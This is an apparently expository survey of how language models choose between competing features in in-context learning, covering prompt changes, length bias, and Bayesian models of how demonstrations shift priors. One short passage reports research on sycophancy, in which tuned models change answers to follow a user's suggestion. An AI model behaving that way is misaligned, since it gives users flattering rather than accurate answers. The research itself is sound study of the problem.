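Researchers tested a version of this reply before in-context learning became common, using models fine-tuned on each task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked when a model learns a feature that always determines the label, and when it relies instead on a misleading feature that usually occurs with the first. They predicted that this would depend on how easily the model could extract each feature.

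To measure this, they trained a model to detect one feature from successively larger portions of data. At each step they counted the bits needed to send the next portion's labels to someone who already had the model's predictions. A feature that the model learns quickly takes few bits in total.

The first experiment used a small recurrent network and sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the true feature was whether the number 1 appeared, which took about 290 bits, the network stopped relying on the misleading feature after training on data with one counterexample per 1,000 examples. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, which took nearly 400,000 bits, the network still relied on the misleading feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

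Lovering and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairs of features. The easier the true feature was to extract compared with the misleading one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease of extraction and counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. They caution that they did not establish a causal link. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to training by reward.

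Pretraining affects which features are easy to use, but a model can recognize a feature long before preferring it. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch, on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Even the versions with little pretraining could use most of the features when tested on each alone. But when a grammatical feature competed with a surface feature, only the public version regularly chose the grammatical one. It usually did so even when the surface feature was as simple as whether the sentence contained the word "the".

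The public version also needed less evidence to change its preference. In one comparison, the grammatical feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title-style capitalization. The public version adopted the grammatical rule when 10 of the 10,000 training examples contradicted the surface rule, while the versions pretrained on 100 million and one billion words needed 100 such examples.

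These models differed in more than the amount of pretraining text. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller collections, and the public version was trained on news and web pages as well as encyclopedia articles and books. Still, the ability to detect grammatical features appeared with far less pretraining than the preference for them. This fits the findings of Lovering and colleagues if extra pretraining keeps making a grammatical feature easier to use after the model can detect it.

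### Tasks and regularities in the training text

Underspecified demonstrations favour neither rule, so a language model's answer to a disambiguating example depends on its prior, which should come from its training documents. Web pages contain huge numbers of reviews next to a star rating or a verdict, and pages that sort reviews by their final punctuation mark must be very rare. This would explain the preference for sentiment, but Si and colleagues did not count such documents, and OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training text.

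Researchers can test the idea by controlling the training data of a small network. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts that required matching a new item to one of three classes, each shown four times. The networks could find the right answer by applying a rule or by comparing the item with the examples, so the training did not favor either strategy. They still generalized by similarity to the examples in the prompt. Chan and colleagues then trained a network on prompts that could be solved only by a rule, and it applied rules to new prompts as well. Adding layers and attention heads without changing the data did not produce this effect.

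Larger language models relied more on rules, and Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary language contains many rule-like patterns, which only large models pick up. Their experiment with small networks establishes that training data can reverse a bias in in-context learning. It does not quite prove their explanation, because the training prompts had the same structure as the test prompts. Whether a model uses rules is also a separate question from which feature it puts in the rule.

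How can a complicated feature win if training favours simple solutions? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe a trade-off that suggests an answer. In one of their tasks, each sequence is a series of balls drawn from an urn, and the network predicts the next ball. The training data come from a fixed number D of urns, each with its own mix of colours. A memorizing strategy works out which of the D urns the balls came from. A generalizing strategy just estimates the mix from the balls drawn so far, so it also works on new urns. After N steps of training, the log-odds between memorizing (M) and generalizing (G), meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are

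η = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

L is a strategy's average loss, or prediction error, on the training urns. K is its complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate from the compressed size of the strategy's code and data. They fit α, β and γ to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction is then an average of the two strategies' predictions, weighted by these odds.

Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Memorizing gives lower loss on the training urns, and this advantage grows with N until the network switches to memorizing. More urns make memorizing more complex, so the switch comes later. With only three fitted numbers, the formula predicted the networks' behaviour across many training runs, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urn task. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that β was lower in wider networks,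 which suggests that the complexity penalty is weaker in larger models.

In language, the trade-off would favour sentiment. Judging sentiment requires complex computation, but it helps to predict text in reviews, letters, novels and arguments, so a large model with enough training would already have learned to do it by the time a user writes a prompt. This goes well beyond the experiments, which used artificial tasks where two strategies accounted for nearly all of the behaviour.

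Some evidence from full-sized language models suggests that the mix of training text matters. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) gave models up to eight demonstrations of turning a statement into a question. For example, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes a question when "have" moves to the front. The demonstrations fit both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where English grammar requires moving "haven't".

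Models with more code in their training text followed the grammatical rule more often. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, clearly outperformed Llama 2, with 70 billion. Mueller and colleagues attribute the difference to code, which may train a model to handle nested structure. However, the CodeLlama they tested had also been instruction-tuned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of code.

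### What instruction tuning adds

The same problem affects the comparison between davinci and text-davinci-002. Mueller and colleagues describe text-davinci-002 as a tuned version of code-davinci-002, which had no instruction tuning. They estimate that about 20% of code-davinci-002's training text was code. Any difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from the code rather than the tuning. The effects of the code and the tuning could also cancel out, so finding no difference between the models would not show that tuning has no effect.

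Davinci strongly preferred sentiment without instruction tuning, so tuning is not necessary for that preference, though tuning may have strengthened the preference in text-davinci-002.

A fairer comparison uses the same model before and after tuning. On the grammatical tasks, code-davinci-002 outperformed its tuned version, text-davinci-002, and every other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 model that Mueller and colleagues tested. Tuning evidently did not create the preference for grammar in this family and may have weakened it. Among the models that had learned the task, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human ratings, generalized worst, but Mueller and colleagues call this result preliminary.

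In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning by exchanging the tuning data of two models, OLMo and T5. They tuned each pretrained model separately on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, using three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning data. On a score of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. The separation was weak even for pretraining, but it reappeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

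Tuning still had large effects on individual biases. One test measured whether a model judges a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is. Both base models scored near zero, but after tuning on their original datasets, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. Most versions kept the same direction when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets. Tuning brought out the bias, and the pretrained model largely determined its direction. Part of the pretrained model's influence may come from architecture, since T5 and OLMo differ in both architecture and training text. Cognitive biases may also have different origins from feature preferences, which the study did not measure.

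*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gives tuning a larger role. It examines models that change an answer because of a cue in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion. Base models almost never changed their answers this way, but they contained a weak version of the internal signal behind the behaviour, which tuning amplified three- to fivefold.

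The same work points out a problem with comparing the base and tuned versions of any recent model. Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and to write some of it. A base model trained on such text may already have picked up preferences from instruction tuning, so a small difference between the two versions would not show that tuning matters little.

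### Predictions that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions when an experiment changes one factor at a time. In the table, a rule is simpler if its description is shorter when written in terms that do not depend on the model.

| Experiment | Simplicity | Training text | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unfamiliar features compete, and one is much simpler | the simpler one wins | no clear preference | no clear preference |
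| Two equally simple features compete, and one decides labels far more often in the training text | no clear preference | the common one wins | depends on the tuning examples |
| The same network trains on different text, with the same tuning | no change | the preference changes | no change |
| The same base model is tested before and after tuning | no change | no change | the preference changes |

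GPT-4's preference for the first bit resembles the simplicity prediction in the top row, but the model has seen too much copying for this to be a fair test. Nonsense features that appear in no document would make a better one. Experiments with small networks by Chan and colleagues and by Deora and colleagues match the training-text prediction in the third row. The work on user suggestions shows that tuning can change how a model responds to a prompt, but it doesn't test which of two features the model would follow.

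The training text is the best-supported explanation for the preference for sentiment over punctuation. A bias toward simpler features would favor punctuation instead, and the preference for sentiment was already strong in a base model. For the sentence-pair tasks, the evidence does not show whether the preferences come from tuning, the training text, or the model's skill at the task.

The effect of simplicity, meaning how easily the model can extract a feature, is harder to test because simplicity should also change with the training text. To separate it from familiarity, researchers would need pairs of features that decide labels equally often in the training text but differ in simplicity. If simplicity matters in its own right, the model should prefer the simpler feature. OLMo would suit this test because its developers have published its training text, so researchers could count how often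 each feature decides a label.

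## Prompt changes meant to favour the intended feature

When a model favours sentiment, a user who wants it to use topic can usually change only the prompt. Si and colleagues tested four ways of changing it, one at a time, with the same tasks and the same two GPT-3 models as in their baseline measurements.

### Four changes to one prompt

The full form of the prompt has two parts that the baseline leaves empty:

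c(D, x) = s + t(x₁) + e(x₁) + v(y₁) + … + t(xₙ) + e(xₙ) + v(yₙ) + t(x)

The plus signs join pieces of text, and t and v are still the template and the label words. The new parts are an instruction s at the top and an explanation e between each input and its label. Meaningful label words change v, and disambiguating examples change the demonstrations D.

Here is each change on a short prompt where topic is the intended feature and sentiment is the competing one.

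```
BASELINE
Input: Lovely movie.             Label: 1
Input: Awful pizza.              Label: 0
Input: A gripping thriller.      Label: 1
Input: Cold soup, rude waiter.   Label: 0

LABEL WORDS
Input: Lovely movie.             Source? movie
Input: Awful pizza.              Source? other
(and so on)

INSTRUCTION
Decide whether each review is about a movie or a restaurant.
Answer 1 for a movie and 0 for a restaurant.
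Input: Lovely movie.             Label: 1
(and so on)

EXPLANATIONS
Input: Lovely movie.             Label: The review is about a movie.
                                 Therefore, the answer is 1.
(and so on)

DISAMBIGUATING EXAMPLES
Input: Lovely movie.             Label: 1
Input: Awful pizza.              Label: 0
Input: A tedious thriller.       Label: 1
Input: Hot soup, kind waiter.    Label: 0
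```

One prompt change is to use meaningful label words, which describe the intended feature, instead of 1 and 0. Where a single word would be unclear, Si and colleagues put a short question such as "Source?" before the label. Label words can also affect the answer directly. For example, a model might continue a movie review with "movie" rather than "other" even without demonstrations, because "movie" fits the text.

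An instruction states the rule once, before any demonstration, and says what 1 and 0 stand for. It adds no information about particular reviews.

Explanations give the reason for every label, using one fixed sentence for each value of the feature. The model continues this pattern, so it writes such a sentence about the test review before answering. This splits the task into judging the feature and then giving the matching number.

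In the experiments, disambiguating examples that contradict the competing feature replaced eight of the sixteen demonstrations. This is the only change that adds evidence about which inputs get which label, and the only one that never names the intended feature.

### Results on GPT-3

The intended feature was the dataset's standard label, such as toxicity or entailment, in some experiments and a competing feature, such as topic, length or punctuation, in others. The table gives the average h-accuracy for the intended feature in per cent, with the change from the baseline in brackets.

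| Prompt | davinci, standard label | text-davinci-002, standard label | davinci, competitor | text-davinci-002, competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 (+11.9) | 66.2 (+7.1) | 62.5 (+15.6) | 54.9 (+24.4) |
| Instruction | 41.1 (+1.6) | 71.3 (+12.2) | 44.5 (−2.4) | 54.7 (+24.2) |
| Explanations | 53.9 (+14.4) | 66.0 (+6.9) | 61.2 (+14.3) | 64.3 (+33.8) |
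| Disambiguating examples | 52.4 (+12.9) | 68.5 (+9.4) | 65.5 (+18.6) | 51.6 (+21.1) |

The averages for the standard label leave out the sentiment task, where there was little left to gain, so the two baselines for each model don't add up to 100.

Instructions did little for davinci, the base model, and sometimes backfired. When the instruction named topic, davinci followed topic on 22.4% of the test reviews, down from 43.9%. For a base model, the instruction is just part of the document, and a document that starts by discussing reviews may be more likely to contain ratings. For text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned model, instructions were the best way to strengthen the standard label, and they worked about as well as label words for strengthening its competitors.

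### Why a score near 50% is not success

Three of text-davinci-002's four averages for the competing features end up close to 50%, which is chance level, even though its gains look large. At 50%, a user who wants to classify reviews by topic gets the wrong label on half of those where the choice of feature changes the label.

This kind of failure is easy to miss in ordinary use. Suppose sentiment and topic give the same label to nine in ten reviews, and the model labels all of those correctly. If its h-accuracy for topic on the rest is 50%, it still labels 95% of all reviews correctly.

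The averages also mix near-perfect scores with very low ones. With meaningful label words, text-davinci-002 followed topic on 99.5% of the test reviews and final punctuation on 3.4%. Si and colleagues list 18 competitors for this model, after merging some similar ones. At least one of the four changes reached 90% for each of six competitors: topic, genre, religion, race, comment length in the toxicity task, and the question word in question answering. For four others, no change reached 50%.

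In three of its tests on lexical overlap, davinci scored 50.0% or 50.1%. Random guessing would typically give a score about a percentage point away from 50%, so davinci probably gave every input the same label.

### Features of meaning and features of form

Si and colleagues conclude that prompt changes work best when the model has no strong preference or already prefers the intended feature. But the strength of the initial preference can't be the whole explanation. In the sentiment task, text-davinci-002 initially followed topic on only 7.6% of the reviews, and disambiguating examples raised this to 99.3%. In natural language inference, the initial figure for lexical overlap was much higher, at 39.2%, yet no prompt change worked well for that feature.

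Another explanation is that some kinds of feature are easier to steer towards. The dataset for natural language inference, MultiNLI, is a good place to look because its competitors include both features of meaning and features of form. Genre is a feature of meaning here, since the subject matter usually reveals whether a text is a government document, fiction or a telephone conversation. Length and lexical overlap are features of form, which a person could check in a language they don't understand. With a list of the relevant words, the same is true of negation. These are the h-accuracies of text-davinci-002 for each competitor, in per cent:

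| Intended feature | Baseline | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Government or telephone | 39.5 | 97.7 | 80.8 | 91.3 | 85.4 |
| Negation words | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Length | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Lexical overlap | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

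Every change made the model favour genre much more. The changes had much less effect for length and overlap, and label words slightly reduced the model's preference for both. Si and colleagues point out that the label words for genre are close in meaning to the text. A passage about budgets makes "government" a likely next word, but nothing in a short sentence makes "yes" a likely answer to "Shorter?".

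The choice of label words complicates this comparison. For all three features of form in MultiNLI, the label words were "yes" and "no". These are also natural answers to whether one sentence implies another, so they may have hinted at the standard label. Length is a useful check because it was a competing feature in all four tasks but had "yes" and "no" as its label words only in MultiNLI.

| Task | Label words for length | Baseline | With label words |
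|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | short, long | 1.4 | 72.3 |
| Toxicity | short, long | 54.1 | 79.7 |
| Question answering | long, short | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| Natural language inference | yes, no | 27.3 | 22.8 |

Label words that describe a feature of form can greatly increase the model's preference for it. MultiNLI's version of length may also be harder, since the model has to compare two sentences instead of applying a fixed threshold. The question word, a feature of form based on whether a question uses either "is" or "was" or a form of "do", is an even clearer exception. The label words "be" and "do", which nearly repeat words in the input, raised it from 20.3% to 99.9%. Naming the feature is not always enough, though, because the label words "period" and "other" raised final punctuation only from 0.9% to 3.4%.

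In the published lists for negation, the label for class 1 is the answer "yes" to "Negation?", but the instruction assigns 1 to sentences without negation. Unless this is a misprint, the label words described the feature backwards, which could explain why they had no effect while the instruction reached 63.4%.

Prompt changes may also fail to make a model use a feature of form because the model can't compute it. This is less likely for the length of single texts, since text-davinci-002 followed length on 96.4% of toxicity comments when the prompt included explanations. On reviews, with the same threshold and almost the same explanation, it followed length on only 57.4%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the model strongly preferred sentiment but had no clear preference for toxicity.

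The results for capital letters were different. The toxicity task had no strong preference to overcome, yet explanations left text-davinci-002 at 52.0%, close to its baseline. Davinci followed capitals on 67.6% of the comments in the baseline and 81.9% with disambiguating examples, but only 57.0% with explanations. It could evidently detect capitals to some extent, but it did worse when it had to state whether they were there, since an explanation helps only if the model can make the judgement it has to write down.

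Prompt changes can also fail to produce a strong preference for a feature of meaning. None of the changes raised text-davinci-002's average for toxicity above 60.6%, even though toxicity had no strong competing feature. People often disagree about which comments are toxic, so the model's concept of toxicity may have been reasonable but different from the one behind the dataset's labels.

### Why a hint can beat evidence

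Eight disambiguating examples contradict the sentiment rule, so an ideal learner would drop it. When the examples favoured final punctuation, text-davinci-002 followed it on only 2.0% of the reviews. An instruction raised this to about 15%, and explanations raised it to 49.5%. With the question word, disambiguating examples reached 31.1%, far below the 99.9% for label words.

Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognizing a task the model already knows, rather than learning from the demonstrations how inputs relate to labels. If so, a hint has an advantage over disambiguating examples because it identifies the task directly. The examples show that sentiment is the wrong feature, but the model must still find the right one among everything else that varies between sixteen reviews.

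This advantage depends on the model and the feature. For davinci, disambiguating examples were the best way to favour a competing feature, with an average of 65.5%. For the topic feature, they worked almost perfectly on both models.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) isolates the effect of informative examples in tasks such as matching a country with a sport or a company with a person. One pool of ten examples left the intended relation ambiguous, and a second pool identified it. Models were more accurate when the two, four or eight examples in a prompt came from the second pool, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples. This is consistent with models using the evidence, although text-davinci-002 made little use of it for punctuation.

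### Length learned from the choice of examples

Examples can also unintentionally move a model towards a feature of the text's form, such as length. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Stephanie Schoch and Yangfeng Ji studied this with five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters and seven two-class datasets covering sentiment, paraphrase and natural language inference. For each prompt, they took the eight shortest examples of one class and the eight longest of the other, all correctly labelled. In one sentiment dataset, the positive demonstrations averaged 10 words and the negative ones 60, including template words.

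These demonstrations are underspecified, since length explains the labels as well as sentiment does. Schoch and Ji divided the test inputs into six equal groups by length. If a model had learned to use length, it should do better on short test inputs than on long ones for the class with short demonstrations, and the reverse for the other class. They found this pattern, which typically grew stronger as they raised the number of demonstrations from about eight to 32, and also grew with the difference in length between the classes. Model size had no consistent effect on the pattern among four versions of one model with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

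They also tested whether demonstrations could undo a length preference already in a model's weights. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which one class was short and the other long. Sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations then counteracted the preference on the three datasets they discuss, while sixteen with the class lengths reversed produced the opposite preference.

These results can be consistent with text-davinci-002's neglect of length in the sentiment task, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model gives the standard label to 90% of test inputs whose length matches the demonstrations of their class, and to 70% of those whose length doesn't. Schoch and Ji would detect an effect of length. But the inputs that don't match are the disambiguating ones, so the h-accuracy for length would be 30%, and the model would still count as preferring the standard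 label.

The tasks differed too, since the two datasets that Schoch and Ji discuss most, HANS and PAWS-X, contain sentence pairs designed to be difficult. When a model predicts the standard label with low confidence, length can more easily affect its answer. The preference they reversed was also recent and came from training on only 200 examples, whereas a preference for sentiment presumably comes from much more text.

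Users can remedy this by balancing the demonstrations. Schoch and Ji suggest that random selection may be enough when length and class are unrelated in the data. When they are related, randomly selected examples will show the same pattern, so the user has to choose examples that break it.

### Instructions and demonstrations in newer models

Recent studies mostly compare instructions with demonstrations, without setting two features against each other as Si and colleagues did. Adding examples to instructions still helps some strong models. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025) measured how well models agreed with expert labels of teaching moves in classroom talk, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Examples raised the score from 0.48 to 0.58 for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 0.38 to 0.57 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 gained less. In *The Atomic Instruction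 Gap* (2025), 15 of 20 instruction-tuned models followed very simple instructions better with three examples, but the overall gain was not statistically significant.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared how Llama models learn a task from demonstrations and from instructions. For each method, they identified the 20 attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that contribute most. Only four to seven heads were in both sets. The internal signals they extracted from instructions worked much better in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which fits with instructions having little effect on davinci.

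Adding the demonstration signal and the instruction signal together usually raised accuracy more than adding either alone. This suggests that combining changes that Si and colleagues tested separately might help. But for some models, Davidson and colleagues got similar results by adding the same signal twice, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger signal rather than from different information.

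An instruction's effect can also depend on the text that follows it. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as if it were another, using 870 ordered word pairs. The instruction alone usually worked, but a single later sentence that used a word in its ordinary sense could weaken or reverse the effect. The same sentence had little influence without the instruction.

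Models also differ in how much a nearby example misleads them. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby demonstration gave one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gave another, which fitted the rule. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer. Most of the others preferred the answer that fitted the rule, and these models tended to be more accurate.

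The largest of these direct contests is in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026). A user instructs the model to answer every question in a certain way, for example by saying only "USA" or by translating the question into Russian. The prompt then includes 1 to 50 prewritten replies in which the assistant does something else, such as saying "EU" or translating into French. The model then answers a new question. These replies differ from ordinary demonstrations because they appear as the model's own earlier behaviour, and a model might reasonably infer that the user had accepted them.

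When the instruction required a fixed phrase, the average rate of following it ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%. After three replies that contradicted the instruction, only six of the 13 models still followed it more than half the time. Models followed instructions more often when the answers were longer and more varied, such as translations, averaging 43% against 27% for fixed phrases. In a follow-up on three models, an instruction to sort questions into "science" and "humanities" was about as easily overridden as one to repeat a phrase. One-word labels, which almost all the experiments on feature preference use, may therefore be unusually easy for a repeated pattern to control.

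The content of the instruction also mattered, though mainly for a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat a statement that agreed with its training, such as "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to repeat the opposite. The gap averaged 12 percentage points across all 13 models. As with GPT-3, a prompt tends to work better when it agrees with what the model already favours.

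Letting the model reason before answering helped a lot in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested this way. For fixed phrases, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64%, and Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68%. But in one case, Hermes-4's reasoning included the fact that the earlier replies broke the instruction and ended with the conclusion that the answer should be "USA", yet its final answer was "EU".

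## How much evidence a strong prior demands

Eight disambiguating examples made text-davinci-002 follow topic almost perfectly, but the same number hardly changed its tendency to ignore final punctuation. Bayes' rule provides a standard for judging such results because it specifies how much a given amount of evidence should change the beliefs of a learner with a given prior.

### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

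Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat in-context learning as a by-product of learning to predict documents. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a model that can infer these from the opening lines will predict the rest better. They call this hidden property the document's concept. In a collection of short biographies, for example, a nationality may follow each name. A prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" resembles such a collection, so the model continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction averages over the concepts θ that the prompt might come from:

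p(answer | prompt) = Σ over θ of p(answer | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

In a classification prompt, each possible rule can play the part of a concept. Suppose the model considers only the intended rule h₁ and the competing rule h₂. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each rule after the demonstrations D, and dividing one by the other leaves

p(h₁ | D) / p(h₂ | D) = [ p(h₁) / p(h₂) ] × [ p(D | h₁) / p(D | h₂) ]

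The posterior odds between two rules equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the prompt's labels under one rule divided by their probability under the other. Underspecified demonstrations fit both rules equally well, so the ratio is 1, and the model's answer to an example on which the rules disagree reveals its prior.

A disambiguating example in the prompt shifts the odds by an amount that depends on the probability the learner assigns to a label being wrong. If that probability is zero, a single example eliminates h₂. If it is 10% under either rule, a label that fits h₁ and contradicts h₂ has a probability of 0.9 under h₁ and 0.1 under h₂, so it multiplies the odds in favour of h₁ by 9. If the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against h₁, three such examples bring them to 1,000 to 729 against, and a fourth brings them to about 6.6 to 1 in favour.

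Xie and colleagues prove a more general version. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is e^(nr), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks towards zero, however strongly the prior favoured it. The proof must also account for the unnatural joins between examples in a prompt. After "German", a biography would go on to an occupation, but the prompt goes on to another person's name. These joins can make a wrong concept look more likely, so the proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the joins obscure. It also assumes that the right concept appeared in the training documents.

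### What eight examples should have done

If each example multiplies the odds by 9, eight examples multiply them by about 43 million. Yet Si and colleagues found that with eight examples, text-davinci-002 followed the competing features on only 51.6% of test inputs on average.

That average mixes very high scores with very low ones, and a Bayesian learner would produce such extremes. Si and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer, so a learner that assigns a 60% probability to the topic rule and 40% to the sentiment rule will follow topic on every review, not on 60% of them. If the model were weighing just two rules, its score for each feature should be close to 0 or 100%, as it was for final punctuation and topic. Lexical overlap did not fit, perhaps because the model could not recognise it reliably.

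The punctuation score is harder to reconcile with the calculation. The prior odds against punctuation may have been worse than 43 million to 1, or each example may have multiplied the odds by much less than 9. If the learner expects 40% of labels to be wrong, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and eight examples multiply them by about 26, which is not enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1. The model may also never have considered a rule about punctuation. The baseline score of 0.9% can't show which explanation is right, because prior odds of 1,000 to 1 and a billion to 1 would both produce a score near zero.

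Even an exact measure of the initial preference would not reveal how easily examples can change it. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, show this with a toy learner that must choose between an old label and a new one. Its prior works like a set of imaginary earlier examples, k_old of the old label and k_new of the new one. After n real examples of the new label, its probability is

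p(new) = (k_new + n) / (k_old + k_new + n)

| Examples of the new label | k_old = 0.3, k_new = 0.01 | k_old = 3, k_new = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 87.0% | 41.2% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 50.8% |

Both versions start at 3.2%, but after three examples one has nearly reversed its preference and the other is about even. A learner with k_old = 300 and k_new = 10 would also start at 3.2% but would need 290 examples to reach 50%. Researchers need to vary the number of examples to find out which kind of prior a model has.

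### A formula for the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this and fitted a formula to the results. They work with log-odds, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and N is the number of examples that fit the intended rule. The constant γ sets how much evidence the examples carry, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. The last term is the effect of directly changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the activations for examples of the intended behaviour, subtracted the average for examples of the opposite behaviour, and added m times the difference to the model's activations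 as it read a new prompt. The constant a converts m into log-odds. Because this shift in log-odds does not depend on N, they interpret it as a change in the prior.

The probability of the intended answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), which reaches 50% when the log-odds are zero. Solving for N gives the number of examples needed:

N\* = [ −(b + am) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

The table shows the probability of the intended answer when γ = 1 and α = 0.5, which makes the evidence grow with the square root of N. These values are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

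| Examples | b = −6 | b = −12 | b = −6, with a shift of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 0.01% | 24% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.03% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 2% | 98% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 50% | over 99.9% |

A prior with log-odds of −6, or about 400 to 1 against, takes 36 examples to overcome. A prior of −12 takes 144, so doubling the log-odds quadruples the number of examples. If each example instead multiplied the odds by 9, adding about 2.2 to the log-odds, three examples would overcome the prior of −6 and six would overcome the prior of −12. Shifting the prior by +2, from −6 to −4, reduces the number of examples needed from 36 to 16. An instruction might also work by changing the starting point, but the experiments varied only examples and activations.

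The value of α matters a great deal. In the illustration, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the thirty-sixth adds only 0.08. Bayes' rule doesn't require this decline when each example is an independent piece of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues include it because earlier studies had found that models' predictions improve as a power of the prompt's length. The formula therefore takes its general shape from Bayes' rule but is partly a description of how models behave.

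The formula describes the models' behavior well. Most of the data came from yes-or-no questions about statements the model might make, with examples answered to fit a personality it does not normally show. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The results were as good or almost as good for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to change its answers.

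The test most relevant to feature preference used flipped labels. Llama 3.1 8B had to classify sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples consistently swapped the meanings of these words. The correlation was 0.96, so the formula extends to a case where the examples contradict what the label words mean. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personality questions.

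These correlations overstate how well the formula predicts. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on held-out values of m, but with the same tasks they had used to fit it. They had to estimate b for each task from the model's behaviour, so the formula can't forecast how many examples an untested feature will need. They also fitted averages over many prompts, and individual prompts vary more. Most importantly, they chose their main tasks partly because they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The formula also approaches 100% as N grows, so those tasks were unlikely to contradict it on that point.

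### Three cases that look alike in a short prompt

A model that fails to follow the intended rule after eight examples may just be updating slowly. If so, the formula applies, and as examples are added, the probability of the intended answer will stay low at first, climb quickly around N\*, and level off near 100%.

The curve may instead level off well below 100%. This would happen if the examples convinced the model of the rule but it still applied the rule unreliably, or if something kept pulling its answers back towards the old rule. Kossen and colleagues found a plateau of this kind with flipped labels. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, allow for one by adding two constants to the formula, a starting accuracy p₀ and a final accuracy q:

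accuracy = p₀ + (q − p₀) / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Finally, the model may not represent the intended rule at all. In Bayesian terms, the rule then has a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise, though the examples can still be evidence against the competing rule. The score might stay where it was, or drift towards 50% if the model stops using the competing rule and answers at random.

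The table compares the three cases using the same invented values as before, with b = −6. For the plateau, p₀ is 0 and q is 70%.

| Case | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow updating | 4% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| Plateau | 3% | 62% | 70% |
| Rule not represented | about 4% | still about 4%, or drifting towards 50% | still about 4%, or near 50% |

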